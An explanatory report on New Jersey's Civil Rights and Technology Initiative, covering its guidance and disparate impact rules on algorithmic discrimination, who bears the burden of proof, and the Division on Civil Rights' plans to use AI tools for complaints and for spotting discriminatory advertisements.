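# New Jersey's Civil Rights and Technology Initiative under Attorney General Matthew Platkin

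## What the initiative is, where it came from and who ran it

The Civil Rights and Technology Initiative is a programme of the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR), the state agency that enforces New Jersey's main anti-discrimination laws. DCR and Matthew Platkin, then the state's Attorney General, announced it on 9 January 2025. The programme addresses discrimination and bias-based harassment arising from artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, and DCR also intends it to bring such technologies into the agency's own work. It began with a guidance document on how existing law applies to automated decisions and a new Civil Rights Innovation Lab. Before the launch, DCR had proposed regulations that address some of the same issues, and these took effect in December 2025.

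### The agency and its law

The Division on Civil Rights (DCR) is part of the Department of Law and Public Safety, which the Attorney General heads. According to *New Leadership in New Jersey* (Hearon, Josephson and Boden, 2026), a blog post from the law firm Duane Morris, the department has about 8,000 employees. Its duties range from prosecuting crimes to representing the state in court. New Jersey is one of seven states with an appointed Attorney General, so a new governor can change the head of the department at once. The Attorney General appoints DCR's director, with the approval of the governor and the New Jersey Commission on Civil Rights.

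The initiative rests on the Law Against Discrimination (LAD), which DCR describes as the oldest state civil rights statute in the country. The LAD forbids discrimination based on race, creed, national origin, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, pregnancy and many other traits, known as protected characteristics. It applies to employers, housing providers, lenders and businesses open to the public, and covers contracting. DCR calls a party bound by the law a "covered entity".

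DCR enforces the LAD by investigating individual complaints and opening its own investigations. Sundeep Iyer, who became director in January 2023, created the first unit for director-initiated investigations and reorganised how complaints are handled. In *Attorney General Platkin Announces Leadership Changes*, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2025) credited the reorganisation with a sevenfold rise in findings of discrimination between 2018 and 2024. The figure comes from a release praising Iyer, and individual findings are hard to compare, but it suggests the agency was trying to get through more cases. DCR later made complaint handling one of the Innovation Lab's jobs.

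Most of the initiative's vocabulary comes from ordinary discrimination law, but "automated decision-making tool" is a new term. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, on its web page *Civil Rights and Technology*, defines it as any technological tool that automates all or part of a human decision. The definition depends on what people use the tool for, however simple the tool is, so it covers both generative AI and decision trees, which sort cases through a fixed series of questions. A landlord who ranks applicants with a simple scoring formula would therefore seem to be using such a tool, as would one who asks a chatbot to rank them.

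Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination that results from using one of these tools. If a lender's software offers Black applicants worse mortgage terms than white applicants with the same finances, the Black applicants suffer the same harm as if a loan officer had set those terms, and the LAD applies in both cases.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when an employer sets a résumé filter to discard everyone over 55. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms people who share a protected characteristic. A filter that discards everyone with a two-year gap in their work history is not based on sex, but it may reject many more women than men because more women have left work to raise children. Whether that effect is illegal depends on the employer's reasons for using the filter and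 on the alternatives. A third kind of discrimination is failing to allow for a reasonable accommodation, for example when a timed online test gives a disabled applicant no way to ask for more time.

### Where the idea came from

On 10 October 2023, Governor Phil Murphy signed Executive Order No. 346, which set up a task force to study AI and recommend what the state should do. Its three co-chairs divided the work among four groups on the government's own use of AI, the workforce, equity and literacy, and economic growth. The task force drew on officials, academics, companies such as Google and Microsoft, and the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey. The New Jersey Governor's Office (2024) published the task force's report on 12 November 2024 in *Murphy Administration Releases Report from Artificial Intelligence Task Force*.

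Very little of that report is about discrimination law. Most of it concerns generative AI in government, jobs and business, and the chapter on equity deals largely with schools and digital literacy. In the last of that chapter's six recommendations, the NJ AI Task Force asked DCR for guidance on how existing anti-discrimination law applies to all kinds of AI. The guidance was to address disparate treatment, disparate impact and failures to provide reasonable accommodations, and to cover employment, housing, credit, contracting and places of public accommodation.

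Eight weeks later, DCR published a document that matched this request almost item for item. It could move that quickly because it had started well before the report came out. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Policy & Legislative Opportunity* (2024), an advertisement for interns to start in September 2024, offered a place to an "algorithmic fairness intern" who would work mainly on the agency's "developing artificial intelligence (AI) initiative". DCR had also proposed its disparate impact regulations, which address automated tools in employment, and had worked with the state's consumer affairs agency on discrimination in home appraisals, including appraisals by automated valuation models.

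Platkin, who headed the department that includes DCR, was a member of the task force, as was a colleague from the Attorney General's Office. The recommendation therefore looks more like an endorsement of work DCR was already doing than the source of the initiative. The launch announcement is consistent with this, since it describes the initiative as "informed by" the task force's work. It is unclear who first proposed the guidance.

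The Innovation Lab has a looser connection to the report, because the task force did not ask for a lab. It asked DCR only for guidance, though it noted in that recommendation that AI may help correct human biases and detect discrimination. It also urged state agencies to try generative AI in small pilots, with people reviewing the output, and a lab inside a civil rights agency fits that advice.

### The launch and the two parts

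In the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's announcement of 9 January 2025, *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance*, Platkin said the initiative would help the state "embrace innovation while also addressing the risks it poses". Iyer similarly described it as a way to support responsible innovation and address the risk of discrimination from new technologies.

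It is not obvious how a document about legal liability supports innovation. The release seems to argue that companies will find it easier to adopt AI if they know what the law requires, and Murphy said the guidance would help them make sure their uses comply. This argument has some merit. But the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) also warns that a covered entity may be liable for a discriminatory tool that somebody else developed. A business that had assumed its software vendor would carry that risk now understands the law better, but perhaps also has a reason to hesitate before buying.

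DCR's web page divides the initiative into two parts. The Innovation Lab uses technology within DCR to improve the complaint process, help with investigations, support outreach and public education, and update internal policies and procedures. The launch announcement adds protocols for using the new tools responsibly. The Algorithmic Fairness Project deals with the use of technology by others, and explains how automated decision-making tools may violate civil rights law and how covered entities can reduce the risk. The guidance belongs to this second part. The launch announcement names the lab in its headline but never mentions the Algorithmic Fairness Project by name.

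The announcement contains differing accounts of the lab's progress. Murphy said that "we are using artificial intelligence to help detect discrimination" and that DCR was deploying advanced technologies. But the description of the lab says that it "will identify and develop technology" and that DCR "will be exploring partnerships". The second account is safer to rely on for the lab's status in January 2025, because DCR had issued a public request for information about AI tools that could spot discriminatory job and housing advertisements, a step that comes before using such tools.

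A week later, on 16 January, DCR held an online panel to introduce the initiative to the public. Platkin and Iyer gave the opening remarks. The flyer, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Innovation and Civil Rights* (2025), lists Emily Armbruster, a legal specialist on DCR's policy staff, as the moderator.

### Staff, partners and money

Armbruster is named at nearly every stage of the initiative. The launch announcement credits the guidance to Armbruster and Kaley Lentini, DCR's Deputy Associate Director for Policy, under the supervision of Trish Perlmutter, the Associate Director for Policy, Outreach and Community Relations. Armbruster was also the contact for applicants to the algorithmic fairness internship. All three had other work, because DCR's Policy Unit covers the whole field of civil rights, drafting regulations, publishing legal resources and reports, and taking part in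 debates over legislation.

The internship was unpaid and took 12 to 15 hours a week for at least ten weeks. Candidates needed some coursework in computer science, AI, public policy or a related subject. The work was to do research and prepare memoranda and educational material.

The evidence for the Innovation Lab is even thinner. Its one known recruitment notice is the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Computer Science Opportunity* (2025), which sought a single unpaid intern for the summer of 2025. The terms were the same, so the minimum commitment was 120 to 150 hours. The intern was to research new technologies and draft a strategic plan for expanding DCR's public training, which is useful work but very different from building software for investigators. Applicants needed three years of undergraduate study in any subject, or one year of a graduate programme related to computer science.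 The preferred software skills were Microsoft Office or Canva, a graphic design program. The notice mentions an "Innovation Lab team" but doesn't identify its members.

Public sources up to December 2026 don't identify a head of the lab or any engineer, data scientist or fellow who worked there. DCR may have assigned existing employees to it or borrowed them from other state offices. But DCR does sometimes name the people in charge of a new unit. The New Jersey Globe article *New Jersey creates school civil rights unit as Trump administration retreats* gave the names and titles of three officials who would lead a section that DCR set up for schools in July 2026.

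The Burnes Center for Social Change at Northeastern University worked with DCR and the New Jersey Office of Innovation on a tool for AI-assisted review of investigations. The center's project page, *FAIR*, lists a project team of two, Arinjay Singh and Dhruv Reddy Tekulapalli, and three "stakeholder collaborators". DCR had said the lab would look for this kind of partnership. However, the page lists DCR as a whole as a partner, rather than the lab specifically, so it is uncertain whether the lab helped arrange the work.

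No budget line for the initiative has come to light. Its money may come from DCR's general funds, which presumably also pay the policy staff's salaries, and outsiders would then be unable to separate it. In November 2024 DCR advertised a related job for a training curriculum specialist, at a salary of about $62,000 to $88,000, but the post belonged to its existing Education and Training Unit (New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, *Program Specialist 2 (Education and Training Curriculum Specialist)*, 2024). A bill introduced on 13 January 2026 would give DCR $3 million for technology, but according to BillTrack50's *S2350* (2026), the money is for updates to NJ BIAS, a system police agencies use to track bias crimes, rather than for the initiative.

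### Who has been in charge

Iyer ran DCR for ten weeks after the launch. On 7 March 2025 Platkin announced that Iyer would return to the Attorney General's Office as Acting Executive Assistant Attorney General, and that Yolanda Melville would take over as director on 19 March. Iyer is a lawyer with some quantitative training. Before law school he directed statistical research at the Brennan Center for Justice, according to his DCR biography. Melville had been Platkin's senior counsel and director of community engagement, and before that a partner in a law firm and an officer of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, in Atlantic City. DCR adopted the disparate impact rules under Melville in December 2025, about five weeks before Platkin left office.

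Mikie Sherrill succeeded Murphy as governor on 20 January 2026. Jennifer Davenport, a career prosecutor and defence lawyer, became Acting Attorney General the same day. The state Senate confirmed her by 38 votes to 0 on 24 February, as Bloomberg Government reported in *NJ Senate Confirms Davenport as AG on Less-Politics Promises* (2026). Davenport kept Iyer, who had risen to Chief Counsel under Platkin, and made him her Executive Assistant Attorney General. Iyer, who had launched the initiative, therefore remained close to the top of the department, though he no longer ran DCR.

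Davenport's stated priorities, as Hearon and colleagues list them, are gun violence, human trafficking, the health and safety of children, including online, the cost of living, and threats to residents' rights from Washington. Algorithmic discrimination is not explicitly on the list. Her office's prominent civil rights announcements in 2026 have been about other subjects. In April she and Melville promised a renewed effort against housing discrimination, with penalties for 14 housing providers over the use of criminal history, as Blackburn (2026) reported in *Davenport says AG's office, Civil Rights Division will refocus on enforcing housing*. The schools section followed on 23 July, according to *New Jersey creates new unit to investigate discrimination in schools* (Knapp, 2026). Melville again spoke as DCR's director, and there is no report since then of anyone replacing her.

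## How to judge whether an automated tool breaks New Jersey law

Two documents explain how the LAD applies to automated tools. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' January 2025 guidance covers disparate treatment, disparate impact and failures to accommodate. The division's *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) cover only disparate impact, but in much more detail, including who has to prove what.

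The guidance creates no new duties. DCR says in the first footnote that the document reflects its understanding of existing law and that it will not enforce the guidance as a substitute for the LAD. An employer who departs from the guidance therefore breaks the law only if it violates the LAD itself. The disparate impact rules, by contrast, are regulations and have legal force, although DCR maintains that they too restate existing law.

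### How a tool becomes biased

DCR traces bias to the design, training or deployment of a tool. Design includes the choice of what the tool should predict. The guidance gives the example of the Internal Revenue Service, which used software to pick people to audit. The first version predicted how likely someone was to have misreported their tax, and it recommended a disproportionate number of lower-income and Black people. A redesigned version predicted the amount of tax underreported, and it recommended more people with higher incomes and more people who were not Black. Both are plausible ways to look for unpaid tax, so an assessor needs to ask what a tool predicts and why the developer chose that.

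Training data can introduce bias. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used low-quality images in a facial recognition system meant to spot likely shoplifters. According to the commission, the system wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of Black, Latino, Asian and female customers.

Deploying a tool can make an existing bias worse. Researchers ran PredPol, a tool that predicted where crime would happen, on simulated drug crimes. They assumed that police would observe more crime wherever the tool sent them, and fed those observations back into it. PredPol then predicted still more crime in the same neighbourhoods. The simulation illustrates how such a loop could work, but because it relies on that assumption, it doesn't measure the size of the effect in any real city.

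### Disparate treatment and proxies

Some tools treat people differently by design. A landlord's software might reject anyone who pays with a housing voucher, although the LAD bars discrimination based on lawful source of income. People can also use a tool in a discriminatory way. If a landlord uses a screening algorithm only on Black applicants, that is disparate treatment even if the algorithm itself has no flaws.

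Proxies are harder to judge. In DCR's example, a landlord wants to rent only to immigrants, believing they are less likely to complain about defects in the property. The landlord's tool selects applicants who supply an individual taxpayer identification number instead of a Social Security number. The tool doesn't use national origin, but only certain immigrants can get one of these taxpayer numbers, so DCR treats the practice as discrimination based on national origin.

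DCR doesn't specify how closely a proxy has to track a protected characteristic. A ZIP code may indicate something about an applicant's race, but much less reliably than a taxpayer number indicates immigrant status. Weaker proxies like ZIP codes probably fit better under disparate impact, where the complainant has to show a disproportionate effect and the covered entity can try to justify the practice.

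### Reasonable accommodation

A tool may also prevent a covered entity from making an accommodation that the LAD requires. If an employer tests typing speed with software that can't register a non-traditional keyboard, an applicant who uses one because of a disability will get an inaccurate score. The employer must accommodate the applicant if it knew or should have known of the need, unless doing so would cause undue hardship.

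Monitoring software raises a similar problem after hiring. It may flag every unusual break, even when an employee has permission to take extra breaks because of a disability or to express milk. DCR warns that the employer may violate the LAD if it accepts the software's recommendation to discipline that employee. A manager could avoid this by checking for accommodations before acting on the flag, provided the manager has the power to overrule the software.

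### Tools bought from a vendor

Under the guidance, a covered entity can be liable for a vendor's tool even if it doesn't understand how the tool works. A covered entity whose practice relies on a vendor's product also "must take reasonable steps" under the disparate impact rules to ensure that the product complies with the LAD.

In an example in the proposed version of this provision, an employer that used a technology company's selection algorithm would be liable for the algorithm's disparate impact "unless the employer took reasonable steps" to prevent it. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey (ACLU-NJ) objected that employers could read this as a safe harbour, a guarantee against liability for anyone who had taken those steps.

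DCR deleted the example and explained that it had never intended to create a defence. The explanation is in its replies to public comments in the adoption notice, also titled *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025). Reasonable steps are compulsory, but an employer that takes them may still be liable if the tool discriminates. The law firm Cole Schotz gives employers the same reading in *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace* (2026). The regulation doesn't state this explicitly, so anyone who reads it without DCR's reply could easily miss it.

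It is also unclear which steps are reasonable. When the New Jersey State Bar Association asked, DCR replied that it expected to say more in future educational material. The best available indication is a footnote in the guidance, which suggests checks on data quality, impact assessments, independent bias audits before and after deployment, notice to the people affected, and attempts to find flaws by attacking the tool. None of these is mandatory, and DCR doesn't rank them.

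### What the rules cover

DCR proposed the disparate impact rules on 3 June 2024, according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Division on Civil Rights Proposes New Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024). The initiative began seven months later, so the rulemaking did not start with it. DCR proposed two substantial changes in November 2024 and took comments on them until 17 January 2025, according to its *Notice of Proposed Substantial Changes Upon Adoption* (2024). It adopted the rules on 5 November 2025, and they took effect on 15 December.

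For employment, the rules define an automated employment decision tool as software, or any other system or process, whose purpose is to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The word "aid" makes the definition very broad. It covers a program that only ranks candidates for a recruiter to consider, as well as tools used in advertising jobs, setting pay and deciding promotions. The rules have no similar definition for housing or credit, but DCR confirmed in its replies that the rules apply to automated tools in every area the LAD covers.

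Section 13:16-3.2(c) then describes three ways in which hiring tools may have a disparate impact:

- A tool that looks for people similar to current employees may reproduce the make-up of the workforce. At a computer science company staffed mostly by white men, it might mark down a résumé that lists "women's field hockey" rather than "football".
- A tool that filters applicants by schedule may exclude people because of religion, disability or a medical condition. An application form that asks about working Monday to Saturday could screen out someone who observes a Saturday sabbath. Such a tool must give applicants a way to request an accommodation.
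- A tool may harm groups on whom nobody has adequately tested it. DCR's example is software that infers personality from facial expressions in video interviews. If its developers tested it mainly on white people without disabilities, it may misread people with darker skin or people who can't make certain expressions. Religious headwear and facial hair may cause similar errors.

The provision on scheduling filters is the most concrete of the three, because an employer can check without statistics whether the form has such a mechanism. The other two describe risks, and a complainant would still have to show a disparate impact.

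A complainant doesn't always have to wait for harm to occur. The rules cover practices that "actually or predictably" have a disproportionately negative effect, so someone could challenge a tool once an employer has approved or announced it, but not while the employer is still debating it internally.

### Who has to prove what

In employment, public accommodations and contracting, a claim has three steps. The complainant must first show that the practice has a disparate impact. The covered entity must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". In employment, this means that the practice is job-related and consistent with a legitimate business necessity. If the covered entity succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest.

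In a housing claim, the complainant must first show a disparate impact. The housing provider must then prove that the practice is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

Both sides need empirical evidence, which the rules define as evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative". A woman can mention that she knows of several men who got interviews when she and her female friends did not, but this isn't enough by itself. Selection rates for men and women would be enough. As in other civil cases, each side has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

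The following example is invented. An employer receives applications from 200 men and 200 women and uses software to choose 160 of them for interview. The software has two settings:

| Setting | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| B | 86 of 200 (43%) | 74 of 200 (37%) | 0.86 |

The employer uses setting A, and a rejected woman files a complaint. Her evidence for the first step is the difference between 50% and 30%. If sex made no difference to the results, about 80 of the 160 people chosen would be expected to be women. The actual number, 60, is about four standard deviations lower, which would very rarely happen by chance.

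At the second step, the employer has to show that the software measures fitness for the particular job. The employer could compare the scores of people it hired with their later performance. Evidence that the software saves recruiters time would probably not be enough, because a fast screen can still predict job performance poorly. The employer also can't rely on the vendor's assurance alone that the tool "finds top talent".

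If the employer produces good evidence, the complainant can, at the third step, point to setting B, which selects the same number of people and narrows the gap considerably. But she also has to show that setting B would achieve the employer's interest, which means finding evidence that it identifies capable candidates. She may not know the setting exists until the employer discloses how the software works.

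Now suppose a landlord's tenant-screening software produces the same figures. The tenant still has to prove the disparate impact, but doesn't have to find setting B. The landlord has to show that neither setting B nor any other less discriminatory method would serve the landlord's interest, such as collecting rent on time. The landlord may describe the options it considered, but DCR rejected the New Jersey Bankers Association's request to let a search for alternatives satisfy the burden.

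DCR gave several reasons for treating housing differently. A New Jersey appeals court used the two-step test in 2004, and DCR has applied it in its own cases. Housing providers also know much more than tenants about their policies and the alternatives, and are far more likely to have a lawyer. ACLU-NJ wanted the two-step test used everywhere, particularly for automated tools, but DCR refused because it had no precedent for doing so outside housing. That is a sound legal reason for caution, but the argument about unequal information seems just as strong for a job applicant rejected by software.

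### Why there is no numerical threshold

For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Setting A, with a ratio of 0.60, is well below this threshold, and setting B, at 0.86, is above it. A smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if very few people applied.

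The New Jersey rules incorporate the Uniform Guidelines by reference, but DCR regards the Guidelines as non-binding and declined to set its own threshold. The New Jersey Apartment Association and the New Jersey Civil Justice Institute, a business-backed group that campaigns on litigation, had asked it to require a "significantly" disproportionate effect. DCR replied that people could mistake any fixed standard for a level below which the law permits discrimination. It also cited the US Supreme Court's observation that courts have judged statistical disparities case by case.

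The invented example supports DCR's position. With 400 applicants, the gap under setting B is a little over one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. With 4,000 applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.86, but the gap would be nearly four standard deviations. A test based only on the ratio would treat both cases alike. The drawback of DCR's approach is that an employer can't know in advance exactly which result is safe.

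The federal guideline has also become less secure. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines on 9 June 2026. The opinion does not stop states from enforcing their own laws, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*.

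### The argument over "equally effective"

DCR's original proposal required a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective". ACLU-NJ and the state bar association asked DCR to remove those words. DCR agreed, arguing that New Jersey courts had not used the phrase in LAD cases and that the federal housing department (HUD) had rejected it in 2023. HUD has since proposed a new disparate impact rule, which the California Civil Rights Department opposes in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026), but DCR's argument from state law doesn't depend on HUD.

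The change matters most when the alternative takes more time or money. An employer might replace an automatic rejection with an individual review of each applicant, which takes longer. DCR wants such a review to remain a possible alternative even if it is "somewhat less efficient or more costly". In the invented example, the employer could not dismiss setting B merely because it required slightly more work from recruiters.

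Business groups objected that the deletion would force companies to adopt less effective practices. The apartment association feared that a landlord could win only by proving that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whatever the cost. DCR answered that an alternative must still serve the covered entity's interest, and called any additional burden on housing providers "minimal".

The two sides also disagree about federal employment law, where DCR's case is weaker than it suggests. As DCR says, the federal statute doesn't contain the words "equally effective". But one of the federal appeals court decisions DCR discusses describes an alternative that would serve the employer's goals "as well as the challenged policy", which sounds like much the same requirement. DCR's stronger argument is that it may interpret New Jersey's statute as more protective than federal law.

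DCR published the guidance on 9 January 2025, a week before comments closed on removing "equally effective" from the test. The guidance already stated the test without those words and cited the proposed rules as a source. This is consistent with DCR's view that the phrase had never been part of New Jersey law, but it also suggests that the agency had largely decided to remove it.

### Cost, authority and insurance

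The bankers' association complained that DCR had not properly considered the cost to small businesses and financial institutions. The New Jersey Business and Industry Association thought it inconsistent to list both automated hiring tools and word-of-mouth recruitment as possible sources of discrimination. DCR replied that the rules prohibit neither practice outright. It also said that the rules created no new standards, so any compliance costs came from the existing law.

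Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) largely agrees that the rules restate existing law, but says they are a sign that DCR may focus on AI hiring tools and other automated screening. A company could therefore face a higher risk of investigation, and spend more on testing, even if its legal duties haven't changed. DCR's reply doesn't really address this added risk and expense.

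Opponents also questioned DCR's authority. The Civil Justice Institute argued that only courts can set burdens of proof, and that the LAD never mentions disparate impact. DCR cited its statutory power to make rules and nearly 50 years of New Jersey cases that recognise disparate impact claims. It added that the LAD doesn't name disparate treatment either. Despite warnings of a "flood" of lawsuits, DCR thought an increase unlikely because courts and the agency already used these tests. Neither side offered a forecast based on data.

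The insurance industry won a clearer concession. Insurers argued that the LAD didn't cover them and that the state's Department of Banking and Insurance should regulate their business. Legal Services of New Jersey wanted DCR to state clearly that the rules applied to insurance. DCR removed three definitions that referred to insurance but said this did not change the reach of the LAD. The rules still set a burden of proof for "housing financial assistance" but no longer define the term. Someone who suspects that an insurer's pricing algorithm discriminates will have to argue from the statute itself.

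### The March 2026 FAQ

DCR published an FAQ about the rules in March 2026. According to Boudjalis's *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, a guide from the consultancy DCI, the FAQ confirms that the LAD applies to a wide range of selection methods and identifies inadequately tested automated tools as a possible source of unlawful disparate impact. It also lists criminal history exclusions, driver's licence requirements, English-only policies and some citizenship requirements. All of these already appear in the rules, so the FAQ seems mainly to emphasise them and make them more accessible, rather than add new law. Boudjalis does not mention any explanation of what "reasonable steps" an employer should take with a vendor's tool.

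Boudjalis also warns employers that passing a federal test may not be enough in New Jersey, because an alternative can count even if it is less valid, more expensive or less efficient than the current practice. DCR's replies clearly support this for cost and efficiency, but less so for validity, meaning how well a test predicts job performance. DCR distinguished validity from effectiveness, and the Uniform Guidelines it incorporated compare procedures that are "substantially equally valid". An employer whose current test predicts performance much better than the proposed alternative would therefore have a reasonable argument at the third step.

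## What the Innovation Lab and the public training were meant to do, and what they did

Besides publishing the guidance and the rules, DCR planned new technology for its own work through the Innovation Lab. It also planned public training on AI for people unlikely to read a regulation. The training is better documented, with sessions dated as late as April 2026, while most public information about the lab comes from plans.

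### The lab's jobs

The plan for handling complaints was the most specific. In January 2025, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) promised on its web page to work with outside partners on a "blueprint for deploying AI-powered tools" suited to its complaint process. It did not commit to buying or building anything, or specify what the tools would do. Such tools could translate a complainant's statement, summarise it for an investigator or rank complaints by urgency. A clumsy summary does little harm if the investigator also reads the original, but a bad ranking could leave an urgent complaint unread for months.

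DCR had good reason to want help, as it received more than 1,000 verified complaints in 2023 (WRNJ Radio, 2026) and officials spoke of a significant increase. It also tried to become more efficient without AI by amending its procedural rules, effective 5 January 2026.

The lab was also meant to help with investigations and enforcement. Trish Perlmutter, who supervised the writing of the guidance, spoke at a public webinar on 9 December 2024, a month before the launch. According to Legal Services of New Jersey's *AI and Access to Justice in New Jersey* (2024), she discussed an "algorithmic discrimination unit" at DCR and the use of AI to enforce civil rights laws, including the Fair Chance in Housing Act, which limits how landlords may use criminal records. The unit may have been an early name for the Algorithmic Fairness Project. The summary does not make clear whether DCR was already using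 AI in enforcement or only planning to.

The only investigation tool known by name is the Burnes Center's FAIR, and the lab's part in it is uncertain.

The New Jersey Attorney General's Office listed better accessibility among the lab's aims in the launch announcement but gave no details. Translation was likely part of it. By spring 2025 the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights offered its statement on immigrants' rights in seven languages besides English and had a language access plan for the year. At the December webinar, Abdul Rehman Khan, who teaches at Seton Hall's law school, argued that anyone designing legal services with AI must first understand the communities they serve. That advice is sensible for the division too, since a translated form does little for someone who doesn't know the agency exists.

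The lab's remaining jobs were public education, internal policies and protocols for responsible use.

### The search for discriminatory advertisements

The most concrete project began before the lab existed. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) issued its *Request for Information* (2024) on 25 July 2024 and asked for replies by 23 August. The January 2025 launch announcement dates the request to "earlier this year", probably because the text was written in 2024. It uses the same phrase for the start of DCR's work on home appraisals, the subject of a public webinar in April 2024.

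DCR wanted to know whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could search job and housing websites for posts that break New Jersey's civil rights laws. The sites' terms of service usually forbid such posts, but DCR said blatant examples were easy to find. The tool would collect suspicious posts, and DCR's investigators and other staff would then consider whether to act.

A language model could have an advantage over a keyword search here. A search for "Section 8" would find advertisements that say "no Section 8", which turns away tenants with federal housing vouchers, but also those that say "Section 8 welcome". A model that processes the whole sentence should be able to tell them apart. It might also detect less obvious wording, such as a demand for proof of employment, which could exclude a tenant who lives on disability benefits.

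DCR asked whether a suitable tool already existed or a developer would have to build one, how DCR would train the tool to recognise violations, and how staff would see the results. It asked how the tool could improve over time so that staff spent less effort on lawful posts flagged by mistake. It also asked about price and whether search engine companies, which already index the web, would work with DCR.

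One question was about websites that block automated visitors. Blocking could affect the fairness of enforcement as well as the cost. If large platforms block the tool and small sites do not, DCR will find more violations by people who advertise on small sites, even if violations are equally common on both.

DCR said in the request that it would not award a contract based on the replies, and that a formal call for bids might or might not follow. No public record has been found that shows who replied, or that DCR later called for bids or bought or built such a tool. The replies should be obtainable under the state's public records law, which DCR warned respondents would apply to their replies, with exceptions for confidential business information.

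The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Pitch A Showcase* describes a conference session on 30 April 2025 at which developers had three minutes each to pitch tools for civil rights agencies. The suggested uses included processing new complaints and identifying discriminatory advertisements. The session listing doesn't mention New Jersey, so it is evidence only that developers were working on the kinds of tools DCR had asked about.

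### What could go wrong

Even an accurate tool would produce many false flags, because most advertisements are presumably lawful. The figures in this example are invented. A tool scans 100,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 break the law. It catches 90% of the unlawful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the lawful ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Lawful (99,000) | 2,970 | 96,030 |

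Staff would have 3,870 advertisements to check, and fewer than a quarter would be unlawful. At five minutes each, this would take one person about eight weeks. If the developer cut the false positive rate from 3% to 1%, staff would have only 1,890 advertisements to check, and nearly half would be unlawful. DCR was therefore right to ask about false positives.

It left out the 100 unlawful advertisements that the tool missed. Staff can count false flags because they read everything the tool flags, but nobody reads the rest. Using staff decisions to improve the tool would not solve this, because they cover only flagged advertisements. The tool might raise fewer false alarms but still miss, for example, most unlawful advertisements in Korean. To find such gaps, DCR staff would need to read a random sample of the advertisements the tool did not flag.

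The tool would miss discrimination that doesn't appear in an advertisement's text. For example, an employer can write a neutral job advertisement and pay a platform to show it only to men.

Sorting complaints is riskier than searching for advertisements. If the tool misses an advertisement, DCR may be no worse off than without the tool. But someone who files a complaint has asked for help, and a low ranking could delay or prevent that help. A mistaken ranking would also be hard to discover, since the complainant might assume that every case takes that long.

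Bias could enter such a tool in the ways that DCR describes in its guidance. For example, a developer might train it on past complaints to predict which ones would end in a finding of discrimination. People with lawyers probably file clearer complaints with better evidence, and may have won more often for that reason. The tool could then rank polished complaints above those from people who write little English or have a disability that affects their writing. A tool that predicted how much harm a complainant faces would rank complaints differently, just as the Internal Revenue Service's audits changed when it changed what its software predicted.

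Federal agencies raised related concerns in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), warning about flawed data, systems whose workings even the developer may not understand, and developers who don't account for the setting in which "private or public entities" will use their product. Opacity matters less for advertisements, because an investigator can read the ad and judge it without knowing why the tool flagged it. It would matter much more if DCR had to explain to a complainant why a case had waited for a year.

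### The safeguards DCR announced

The main safeguard in the request for information is human review. Under that plan the tool could not start a case by itself, which should protect landlords and employers from many false flags. Human review protects them less if hurried staff trust the tool too readily, and it would not catch violations the tool misses.

The promised protocols could address these problems, but no published version has been found. DCR also said it would consult experts, technologists and stakeholders, but did not name them. The request for information contains no question about bias testing or the tool's accuracy in different languages. The request was only a first step, so DCR may have intended to raise these points with a vendor later. Still, DCR's guidance recommends impact assessments and independent bias audits to covered entities, and it would be reasonable to expect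 the same for a tool that DCR itself uses.

### The launch panel and the first training

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (DCR) advertised the online panel of 16 January 2025 under two titles. The launch announcement called it "Innovating Fairness" and described it as an event to launch the lab. DCR's flyer called it "Innovation and Civil Rights" and promised 75 minutes with "national experts in algorithmic fairness" on the risks and benefits of new technologies. The public records found so far name only Platkin, Iyer and the moderator, Armbruster, as speakers, and they don't give the attendance.

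The first known training was on 3 February 2025. The course, "AI and Algorithmic Discrimination", covered the LAD's protections in employment, housing and places of public accommodation, and ways for individuals and companies to reduce bias in automated systems. DCR scheduled two hours for it. The New Jersey Library Association also advertised the session to its members, but NJLA's *AI and Algorithmic Discrimination* lists it as one hour.

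DCR also offered the course to library staff through LibraryLinkNJ, a library organisation. LibraryLinkNJ's *AI and Algorithmic Discrimination* limits attendance to 50 and says there will be no recording. DCR expected people to join individually, keep their cameras on where possible, and take part in polls and discussion. Librarians are a good audience because members of the public often ask them for help with online job and housing applications.

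These conditions are normal for DCR's training unit. According to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *DCR’s Education and Training Unit*, courses are free, take place on Zoom and may be cancelled if too few people register. Groups can also request private sessions, so the unit may have taught AI courses that no public calendar lists.

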